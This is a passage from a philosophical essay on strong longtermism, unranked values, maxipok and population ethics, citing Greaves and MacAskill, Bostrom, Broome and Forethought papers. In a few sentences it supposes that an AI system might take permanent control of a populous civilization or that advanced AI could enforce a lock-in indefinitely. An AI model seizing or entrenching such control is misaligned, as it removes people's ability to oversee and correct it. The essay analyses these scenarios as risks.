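Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give estimates that make the test more concrete. They define *strong longtermism* as the view that the most important feature of present actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now. Their main version, which concerns value, holds that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

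They use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as a rough upper limit on near-term benefits. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing risk. A reduction is better only if the value of the future, on every admissible scale, exceeds 0.025 divided by the reduction in risk that $100 buys.

| Spending | Reduction in risk per $100 | *L*-min needed, in lives saved today |
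|---|---|---|
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 in 10¹² | 25 billion |
| Preparing for pandemics | 2 in 10¹⁶ | 125 trillion |
| Detecting large asteroids | 3 in 10¹⁹ | 83,000 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that the future will contain at least 10²⁴ lives in expectation. On a scale that counts each of these as much as a life saved today, all three kinds of spending pass easily. They also use a very cautious figure of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. With that figure, work on AI passes by a factor of 4,000, pandemic preparation narrowly fails, and asteroid detection fails by a factor of about 800. The AI row is the least secure, because it relies on their estimate that a billion dollars of careful spending would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least one part in 100,000, and they acknowledged that there was no hard quantitative evidence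 to guide such an estimate.

They also defend a version about what people ought to do. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They think that today's most important decisions meet these conditions. An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available, so their requirement is itself a relative threshold that permits a small shortfall. If *L*-min is too low, however, the stakes are enormous on one scale and modest on another, and there is no single largest benefit to be close to. It is then unclear what the argument requires, and someone who buys bednets chooses an undominated option.

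In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson reports the common suggestion that longtermism is clearly false if one denies consequentialism, utilitarianism, the total view of betterness or expected value theory. One might also try to reject longtermism by denying completeness, but this works only with a further claim about which scales are admissible.

### Scales on which the future counts for little

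The most familiar candidate is a *person-affecting* scale, which counts only the interests of people who exist whatever we choose. Future people whose existence depends on our survival add nothing to it, but *L* is still above zero because extinction in the near future would kill about eight billion people already alive. A one-percentage-point cut in that risk saves 80 million of them in expectation, so even on this scale it beats almost any benefit that a government or charity could offer instead. The scale makes a difference when the cuts are small. Eight billion lives is less than a third of the 25 billion needed for spending on AI to beat bednets.

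Bostrom (2026) shows that the same scale reverses his trade between risk and delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when to launch an AI that could cure ageing, considering only the interests of existing people. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without the AI and 1,400 with it. If launching at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

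Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait, and in most of the cases he models, the best delay is at most a few years. If we treat a 40-year life expectancy as a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, each year of waiting reduces people's expected benefit by about 2.5%. When the risk is low, cutting it by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of only about five months, compared with ten million years in the 2003 argument. By this measure, value depends on who is still alive at the launch, so it doesn't accrue evenly over billions of years.

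Suppose both scales are admissible, and a ten-year pause would lower the risk from 5% to 4%. The pause is better on the impersonal scale and worse on the person-affecting one, so pausing and launching are unranked. If the pause instead lowered the risk from 40% to 10%, it would be better on both. About 78% of people would live to see the launch, which would then have a 90% chance of going safely, so a person's average chance of surviving would be about 70%, compared with 60% without the pause. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes the person-affecting stance as possibly one component of a more complex view, which is how an admissible scale would treat it.

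Greaves and MacAskill point out that some risks don't depend on whether extra people have value. For example, an AI system or a dictator might take permanent control of a civilization that remains populous. A scale that gives no weight to how many people exist may still give great weight to how well they live, so *L*-min can be much higher for preventing a lasting tyranny than for preventing extinction. They set aside the view that there is a neutral range within which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, which bears directly on the test. A scale that limits how good a future can be, but not how bad, could make *L* negative.

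A low *L* can also come from facts instead of values. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and questions how long humanity will last. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Adding up the later centuries, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it, gives

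*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. With a risk of 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Even eliminating the risk entirely is therefore worth no more than one extra century. In this model, greater danger also makes it less likely that the people saved will have a long future, although people who think humanity is in great danger usually take this as a reason to make reducing the danger a priority.

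In the model, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of five centuries when the risk is 20%. At ten billion lives per century, *L* is about 50 billion lives. Work on AI would still pass the test, by a factor of two, while pandemic preparation and asteroid detection would fail badly.

Thorstad argues that people who believe the risk is high can restore an astronomical value only by assuming that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He considers this assumption poorly supported. But it doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1% chance that humanity will last a million centuries adds ten thousand centuries in expectation. Someone who wants a low *L* on these grounds therefore has to be almost certain that the danger will persist.

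### Unranked values and unranked actions

Thorstad's argument lowers the expected value of the future on every scale that counts future lives, but it doesn't by itself make anything unranked. Uncertainty can leave options unranked if the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, even when everyone agrees on the value of every future. Greaves and MacAskill describe *imprecise* approaches, which represent a chooser by a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one value function. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every pair. Suppose the future is worth exactly 10¹⁴ lives, but a billion dollars might cut the risk by one part in 100,000 or by only one part in ten billion. Each $100 then saves either 100 lives or 0.001. Spent on bednets, it saves 0.025, which lies in between, so the two ways of spending money are unranked. Greaves and MacAskill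 think the lower figure for risk reduction would be unreasonable as a single best estimate. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes it, but with less confidence. Sen would call this gap in the ranking tentative because better evidence could close it, whereas a disagreement between value scales could remain even with all the evidence.

Outcomes that nobody has thought of are another source of unranked actions. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a medieval longtermist who might have backed spreading Christianity by force, with no idea what science would later achieve. They respond by adding a catch-all state, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and continuing as before. But the catch-all also needs a probability and a value, and if nothing supports one figure over another, the chooser is back to an imprecise set. *Incomparability Implies Nihilism* uses unforeseen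 effects to attack unranked values themselves. Even trivial acts have huge consequences that nobody can predict, so if some of the resulting histories are unranked, it may seem that no act is ever better than another. This is a larger version of Hare's puzzle of the two boxes. If two acts give the same chances of every unforeseen history, those histories contribute equally to both expected scores on every scale, and a small certain benefit makes one act better. The nihilist conclusion follows only for someone who, like the deferentialist, compares the acts history by history. Greaves and MacAskill likewise think that unforeseeable effects cancel out in everyday choices. They don't claim this for large philanthropic decisions, where the intended effects on the far future are supposed to determine which option is better.

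### Maxipok and the futures between the extremes

Bostrom turned the conclusion of his argument into a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Like Simon's scale with two values, maxipok divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, but it then requires maximizing the probability of a satisfactory one.

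Maxipok appeals to anyone who can't rank futures, because if Small and Large are both OK, the chooser never has to compare them. But it also ignores comparisons nobody disputes. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of Small and another gives an 89% chance of Small-plus, and both otherwise lead to extinction, which scores 0. With the scores used earlier, the first policy is worth 7.2 and 3.6 on the two scales, and the second is worth 8.01 and 4.45. Maxipok requires the first policy even though the second is better on both scales, whereas satisficing can permit dominated options but doesn't require them.

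*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes a similar objection with a case called Strong World Government. In this case, advanced bioweapons let small groups of terrorists kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. Maxipok favours the government. But if survival without the government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has one of 95.

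The paper divides the impact of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action. Measuring value from the level of a catastrophe, the change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the overall change is −4. Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

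This result depends on the 5% figure, but not on how much the future is worth. The government's benefits and harms balance if it reduces the value of civilization by 1%. A scale based mainly on the number of happy lives might put the loss at 0.5%, while one that gives great weight to freedom might put it at 20%. If both scales are admissible, accepting and refusing the government are unranked, and maxipok settles the choice only by ignoring the size of the loss.

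#### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would be a reliable guide if trajectory impact were always negligible. *Beyond Existential Risk* traces the idea that it always is to an assumption it calls *Dichotomy*, under which nearly all the probability lies on futures with either close to zero value or some very high value, whatever we do. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

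One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that decent civilizations may all develop towards the best form of society. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another possible reason is a low upper limit on value. A third is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, so that a future without it would be almost worthless by comparison. The paper takes no firm view on this, but points out that different groups may control different parts of space. If those who find the best use control 30% of the resources, the future achieves roughly 30% of the possible value and so belongs to neither cluster.

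The paper argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system may be able to defend it permanently. According to the paper, such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. This is a reply to anyone who accepts the argument so far but thinks that only catastrophes matter, because the effects of everything else fade with time.

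*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) presented a shorter form of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers defended maxipok. One replied that a heuristic can't be false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other heuristics. Bostrom had offered maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb. The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. This would cover many tyrannies, but not the world government that loses 5% of the value.

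A partial ordering raises a different problem for Dichotomy. Futures might fall into two clusters on every admissible scale, but which futures belong to which cluster could vary between scales. A galaxy full of simple, blissful minds could be close to the best possible outcome on a scale that counts only pleasure and close to worthless on one that counts knowledge and freedom. There would then be no single class of OK outcomes whose probability one could maximize. Without choosing between the scales, a defender of maxipok could at most recommend avoiding the futures that are catastrophic on all of them.

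Another reader in the forum discussion gave a practical reason for doing something like this. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. Rival governments are like rival scales in this respect. This is a good argument for using maxipok as a basis for treaties, but not for choosing Small over Small-plus when both carry the same risk.

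### From unranked values to floors

In *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, an essay posted on the same forum, Ben Yeoh draws on Chang's work on parity and on doubts about whether "better than" is transitive. He argues that if these ideas apply even in some cases, longtermists should stop letting expected value decide everything. He recommends side-constraints, "satisficing floors for near-term duties" and limited diversification towards reducing extreme risks.

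Unranked values permit spending on the present but do not require it, so they do not support such a floor. In a budget of ten units, let each unit buy either a present benefit worth 1 on every scale or a one-percentage-point cut in risk, and let the floor reserve three units for the present. If *L* ranges from 10 to 10³⁰, each cut is worth 0.1 on the lowest scale and 10²⁸ on the highest. Moving a unit from one use to the other always raises the total on one of these scales and lowers it on the other, so all eleven ways of splitting the budget are undominated. Sen's rule therefore permits reserving three units for the present, but it also permits reserving none, which the floor would forbid.

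If *L*-min is a million, the inference fails in another way. Each cut is then worth at least 10,000 on every scale, and the best split gives nothing to the present. The floor would require a dominated split, so a gap in the ordering could not justify it. Duties to people alive today might, and Yeoh's phrase "near-term duties" suggests he has these in mind. But if such duties exist, they would call for a floor even if the ordering were complete.

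A floor also doesn't ensure that people spend the money it reserves well. If two programmes that distribute malaria bednets cost the same and one saves more lives, either may meet the floor, but the better one dominates the other if nothing else differs. Someone who holds that some values cannot be ranked can therefore insist on the better bednet programme without saying whether bednets are better than asteroid detection.

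Gaps in the ordering do give some support to a floor when a funder divides a budget every year. A series of changes between unranked allocations can do harm on every scale, as with the switches from A to B to A-minus. A minimum score on each scale would limit that harm.

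## Adding people to the future: neutral ranges and how far they reach

According to a common view about creating people, adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. This view yields scales on which human survival has a negative value, even if everyone in the future has a life worth living. If the view is right, the vast number of future lives in Bostrom's argument may leave survival and extinction unranked.

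### The intuition of neutrality

In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and points out how heavily people rely on it. For example, someone saved by a safer road may later have descendants, whose combined welfare is usually much greater than that of the person saved, but Broome knew of no economist who had counted these descendants when valuing road safety.

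The intuition has limits. Adding a life full of suffering makes the world worse, and some people think that adding an extremely good life makes it better. The *neutral range* is the band of lifetime welfare between these extremes, within which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

Broome shows that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good" throughout a neutral range. Suppose that a welfare of 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and that the neutral range runs from 0 to 10. A couple can have no child, or a child whose life will go at level 3 or at level 7, and their choice affects nobody else. If "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good", having the child at either level would be exactly as good as having no child, so having the child at 7 would be no better than having the same child at 3. That is plainly false,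 because the child is better off at 7 and nobody else is affected. This is the small-improvement test from the dessert example, applied to a life. At most one level of welfare can be neutral in the sense of equality, so if there is a whole neutral range, a world with an extra person in that range must be unranked with the world without them.

### The critical-range view

Ranking futures by total welfare, as Bostrom's argument does, implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson avoided this by subtracting a fixed *critical level* from the welfare of each life before adding. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) recounts that Broome objected that a single level is hard to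 identify and justify, and that Blackorby and Donaldson answered in 1992 by replacing it with an interval. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1996) set out the full theory, building on a suggestion of Parfit's.

Let *W*(*X*) be the total welfare in future *X* and *N*(*X*) the number of people who ever live in it. The value of *X* at critical level *c* is

*V*_c(*X*) = *W*(*X*) − *c* × *N*(*X*),

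and *X* is at least as good as *Y* if and only if *V*_c(*X*) ≥ *V*_c(*Y*) for every *c* in the range. Each *c* is one admissible value function. The scales agree about how well people's lives go and disagree only about how good a life must be before adding it improves the world.

Some versions of the theory require a strict inequality at every *c* when the two populations differ in size. Bossert and colleagues show that the two versions, which many philosophers had treated as one, give different results when futures tie at an end of the range. Adding someone at exactly 10 improves the world on the formula above but leaves the worlds unranked on the strict version.

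With a range from 0 to 10, the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at level 100 are never worse than a crowd of any size at level 1, because the crowd's score is negative when *c* is 10. But if the crowd exceeds a trillion, the ten billion are not better either.

Parfit's own idea was *imprecise comparability*. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, explains it by comparing a lifetime's achievement with a gourmet meal. The achievement adds far more to a life, but no unit could show that it adds exactly 6.4 times as much. Chang suspects that Parfit still took rough versions of "better", "worse" and "equal" to be the only options, and argues that imprecise equality is really parity. Whether the relation is called imprecise equality or parity, "not worse than" is not transitive. Someone may therefore consider a long chain of populations,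 each larger and slightly worse off than the one before, and accept that no step makes the world worse, yet deny that the last population is as good as the first.

The range view ranks any two futures with the same number of people by total welfare, because *c* × *N* cancels out. A is therefore always better than A-minus, and Small-plus is always better than Small. Thornley, in *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, counts this as a defect, because a turbulent life of great highs and lows seems unranked with a drab life of Muzak and potatoes, and the range view can't leave them unranked.

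### A quadrillion extra people

Suppose 10¹⁵ extra people could live at level 5, in the middle of the range. The table shows how much this addition and some related changes would alter value at the two ends of the range. All the figures are invented.

| Change | When *c* is 10 | When *c* is 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10¹⁵ people at 5 | −5 × 10¹⁵ | +5 × 10¹⁵ | Unranked |
| Take 30 units from each of 10 billion existing people | −3 × 10¹¹ | −3 × 10¹¹ | Worse |
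| Do both | −5.0003 × 10¹⁵ | +4.9997 × 10¹⁵ | Unranked |
| Add 10¹⁵ people at 20 | +10¹⁶ | +2 × 10¹⁶ | Better |

Suppose ten billion existing people each lose 30 units, enough to bring a life down from 35 to 5. If nothing else changes, the result is worse on every scale. If the extra people are also added, the loss barely changes either score and the result is unranked. The existing people would have to lose 500,000 units each before the combined change was worse on every scale.

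If the extra people live at level 20, adding them makes the world better whichever *c* we choose, and the astronomical waste argument applies in full. Adding *N* people with average welfare *m* changes the value by *N* × (*m* − *c*), so which case applies depends on the average. If half of the 10¹⁵ people lived at 5 and half at 20, the average would be 12.5 and adding them would be better.

Blocking the waste argument for good lives of every kind therefore requires a neutral range with no upper limit. Broome allows for such a range, but it implies that adding a life, however wonderful, never makes the world better.

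### Greedy neutrality

Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy*, because it swallows up real losses. His argument for this doesn't depend on the formula or on large numbers. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a version with two people:

1. Afryea exists alone, at level 5.
2. Adding Beom-seok at level 1, which is in the neutral range, does not make the world worse.
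3. Moving from 5 and 1 to 4 and 4 makes it better, because the same people then have more welfare in total and share it equally.
4. So the world with both at 4 is not worse than the world with Afryea alone at 5.

Afryea has lost a unit, and the only other change is supposedly neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should be bad together, but in this case they are not. The same problem arises with gains. If Afryea rises to 6 and Beom-seok is added at 1, the result is not better than Afryea alone at 5.

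Broome's main example is global warming. He expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, and tens of millions in all. It will also raise or lower the number of people who are ever born, and such changes tend to persist through all later generations. The more two populations differ, the less likely it is that we can rank them. So if there is a neutral range, global warming is probably not bad overall, and neither is any tax or school policy that affects birth rates. Broome found this conclusion absurd, so he gave up the idea of a neutral range.

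#### Living with greed

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that "neutral" can mean either that a change makes no difference to value, so that we may ignore it when weighing everything else, or only that the result is neither better nor worse. The range view uses the weaker meaning, which gives us no reason to expect that a bad change plus a neutral one will be bad. The view is therefore consistent, but it can't justify the economists who leave out the descendants, because they need the stronger meaning.

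Broome also thought it suspicious that a mere addition should leave worlds unranked. In the usual examples of unranked options, two values clash, such as loyalty to a parent and loyalty to a country, whereas here one world just has more of what the other has. Rabinowicz answers with his analysis of value in terms of permissible preferences. Some people favour adding a person only if that person's life will be very good, while others favour it for less good lives too. It seems dogmatic to insist that only one of these attitudes is permissible.

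Others accept greediness. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Gustafsson (2020) defends a version of the view with a category of "undistinguished" lives. A published correction adds that it should not seem strange that enough undistinguished lives are incomparable even with many very bad lives.

Thornley's version of the objection makes this harder to accept. It compares two populations. The first has ten billion people at level 100 plus another 250 billion at level 1, whose lives contain a little happiness and no suffering. The second has ten billion people at −100. When *c* is 10, the first scores −1.35 × 10¹² and the second −1.1 × 10¹², so the first is not better. Yet everyone in the second population has a terrible life, while nothing bad happens to anyone in the first. Most people will be more confident that the first population is better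 than they are in the neutral range.

Qizilbash argues in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* that one form of the view can answer the complaint that the range is too wide. But with 10¹⁵ extra people at level 5, the loss of 30 units each would count as a loss again only if the range were narrowed to less than 0.0003 units either side of 5. A narrow range does leave more future lives outside it, and adding those lives is clearly better or clearly worse.

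Thornley prefers instead to place the imprecision in how much of a given good it takes to outweigh a given bad. He says this avoids the most worrying cases of greed, presumably because we can evaluate a life with nothing bad in it without such an exchange rate. His approach can also leave populations of the same size unranked.

### One level with a vague location

Broome keeps the formula in his own theory but interprets the range as vagueness about where a single neutral level lies. On his view, adding a person above that level is better and adding one below it is worse.

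Broome had argued that vagueness rules out a range of unranked additions. On his argument, the top of any such range must be vague, so for some very good lives it is indeterminate whether adding them makes the world better, although it definitely doesn't make it worse. Broome held that this combination is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether *x* is better than *y*, it must also be indeterminate whether *y* is better than *x*. Rabinowicz reports a counterexample by the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that the first has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the first is the better philosopher, but the second definitely isn't. Broome has acknowledged the force of this criticism.

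The vague reading is just as greedy. In an example from Rabinowicz, Adam and Eve live alone at wellbeing levels 30 and 40. In the alternative, they and a hundred other people all live at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the crowded world is better, by 204 to 68. If it is 3, the original is better, by 64 to 0. Broome replies that he no longer calls these additions neutral, so nothing neutral is cancelling out the loss to Adam and Eve. He is right about the word, but his theory still doesn't imply that the crowded world is worse.

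The two readings differ on whether someone may decline to add people whose welfare falls in the neutral range. If adding them is unranked against not adding them, someone who declines definitely does not pass up anything better, so Sen's rule permits the choice. If the neutral level is vague, it is indeterminate whether they pass up something better, and therefore whether the rule permits the choice.

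Broome also suggests that the intuition may really be about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one, and perhaps nobody is responsible for the size of humanity's population. On this view, people may choose a worse option, but that permission, like satisficing, would need its own defence.

### Extinction

If future people would live at level 5, survival and extinction are unranked. Suppose that extinction takes 30 units from each of ten billion living people and prevents 10¹⁵ later lives. The change in value ranges from about −5 × 10¹⁵ to +5 × 10¹⁵, so killing everyone alive would not make the world worse. Few people who feel neutral about creating happy people want to accept this.

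The view doesn't favour extinction either. Some philosophers have argued that if adding happy people doesn't make the world better but adding miserable people makes it worse, it would be better for humanity to end, because some future lives are sure to be miserable. Mogensen replies that this overlooks greed. Adding two people at level 1 to Afryea's world doesn't make it worse. If those two people were instead at levels −1 and 5, the same people would exist and the gain would outweigh the loss, so the world would plausibly be better than with both at 1. It would therefore not be worse than Afryea's original world, even though one of the added people has a bad life.

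Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, accepts neutrality but bases a different reason to prevent extinction on the value of humanity itself. In Fanciullo's summary, humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are. Mogensen warns that greedy neutrality may also prevent this value from making survival better than extinction. In the example, humanity's survival would have to be worth more than the combined welfare of all the future people, which is 5 × 10¹⁵ units on the scale where *c* is 10. Frick might answer that we respond to such a value by protecting the thing that has it, not by adding it to a sum. That would be a reason to preserve humanity even if the betterness ordering doesn't rank survival against extinction.

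Uncertainty about future welfare matters more than any of these replies. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) extends the range view to prospects by comparing expected scores at every *c*. They prove that anyone who uses several scales in this way, ranks all populations of the same size, and accepts Personal Good and some background axioms must use this form. Adding Negative Dominance shrinks the range to a single level. But anyone who compares prospects by expected scores on several scales already has to reject Negative Dominance, so they can keep a wider range.

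Suppose survival leads to 10¹⁵ people, who will live at 20 with probability *p* and otherwise at 5. At the least favourable level, *c* = 10, the expected gain per person is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is more than a third. If the very good future would also be a thousand times larger, a probability of about one in 2,000 is enough. A small chance of a huge and excellent future can thus make survival better on every scale, even if most of the probability lies within the neutral range. A small chance of a huge and miserable future could likewise make survival worse on every scale.

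### Settling space

The range view implies that leaving space empty wastes nothing if the people who would have lived there would have had lives within the range. It also implies that filling space is not a mistake, even if doing so makes people on Earth much worse off. Sen's rule permits either carrying out or refusing a settlement programme that takes 30 units from each of ten billion people to create 10¹⁵ others at level 5.

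It does not permit settling space badly when a better option is available. It is better at every *c* for the same 10¹⁵ people to live at level 6 instead of level 5. A smaller settlement can also be better. A settlement of 9 × 10¹⁴ people at level 7 scores higher than one of 10¹⁵ people at level 5 for every *c* between 0 and 10, because total welfare is higher and *c* is subtracted for fewer people.

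A programme that takes centuries can also go from A to B to A-minus. People in one generation give up the 30 units each to begin settlement, which is unranked with not beginning. A later generation cancels the programme before anyone has been born in space, which is unranked with continuing. The result is worse than never having started, because people have given up the full 30 units each for nothing.

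### A small, very happy future and a vast one

The same formula can show whether Small and Large are unranked. If everyone lives for a century, Small contains 10¹⁴ lives in total and Large contains 10¹⁶. We assume the lives in Small are at level 100.

If people in Large live below level 1, Small is better at every *c* above 0, because its total welfare is higher. If they live between 1 and 10.9, the two futures are unranked. Above 10.9, Large is better at every *c*, even if each person in it has only about a tenth of the welfare of someone in Small. Large has a hundred times as many people, so lives just above the neutral range are enough to outweigh Small's higher quality of life.

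A neutral range therefore keeps a vast future from being better than the small one only if the people in the vast future live fairly modest lives. If people in Large would live at 20, Large is also better than Small-plus, and a generation that prefers Small-plus can't defend its choice by saying that nothing better was available.

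## Common-sense utopia and the near-best future

A free and abundant world of a hundred billion happy people is close to most people's idea of utopia. But a generation that settled for it might give up something far better, because a civilization spread across many galaxies could contain vastly more good lives. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of futures. A world that seems wonderful to everyone in it could still fall well outside that range.

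### Measuring futures against the best one

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best* future, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%. On their scale, extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. A future *F* between them has value *v*(*F*) = *p* if having *F* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

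So a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than the certainty of a future that is less than mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious for futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that a gamble can be better to hope for but still wrong to take, for instance because it imposes large risks on other people.

The percentages also affect how to prioritize between ensuring survival and improving the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we do, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill thinks progress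 on the second task is probably harder, so he concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

### How a wonderful world could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example of a very good future is *common-sense utopia*. In this future, about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

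Such a world could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. It might be far too small, which they could miss because having more people elsewhere wouldn't make them better off. If it contains digital minds, people might own them as property, or might give them so many votes that human values lose all influence. Its people might fill the world with blissful machines, which would waste almost everything if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. Or they might pursue knowledge and friendship when only the quality of experience matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

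They suggest that one flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

In their toy model, a future's score is the product of five factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average score is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that score, and roughly one in 4,000 reaches 90% of it.

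These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, about 13% of futures are mostly great.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since no factor can be negative. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the series left these futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely or not worth considering.

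A model of this kind doesn't have to rank every pair of futures. If one future scores higher on every factor, its product is higher whatever the weights. But a world of happy, free clones and a world of happy, diverse people without freedom could be unranked if diversity gets more weight on some admissible scales and freedom gets more on others.

### Views on which value has no limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views would make eutopia easy to reach. They imagine that humanity survives but that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. If mostly-great futures are very unlikely under these conditions according to a view, say below 1%, they call that view *fussy*. The more likely such futures are according to a view, the more *easygoing* it is.

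On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good a world can be. The version they find most plausible is linear, meaning that the greatest achievable value is roughly proportional to the resources people control. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

Reaching all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably much better than nearly all the others, just as the largest cities are much larger than most. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about how good the experiences of other kinds of minds could be. But if value per unit of resources does vary this much,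 linear views are fussy, because a mostly-great future has to put most of the available resources to something close to their single best use.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which many people reject. If common-sense utopia occupies one of the 10²² star systems within reach, and uses its resources as well as possible, it is worth about 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ as much, or about 10¹⁷ times more than common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views with this implication fanatical and consider bounded views as an alternative.

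### Views on which value has a limit

A *bounded* view puts a ceiling on how good things can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on nearly all bounded views, a good civilization could not get close to that ceiling without filling the universe.

If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it makes almost no practical difference. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilizations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small interval, a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so the view works like a linear one.

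The limit could apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. A serious problem with such a view is that it can rank one prospect above another even if the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. But if the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia may come close to it, depending on how the view combines good and bad things.

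In this example, one unit is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and one unit of bad balances one unit of good. The bounded function is *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), so *f*(1) = 0.5 and the limit is 1. A view that aggregates *separately* applies the function to the goods *g* and the bads *b* and then subtracts, giving *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*). A view that aggregates *jointly* subtracts first, giving *f*(*g* − *b*). The function and the scores below are illustrative.

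| Future | Goods | Bads | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five units of good | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten units of good and one of bad | 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
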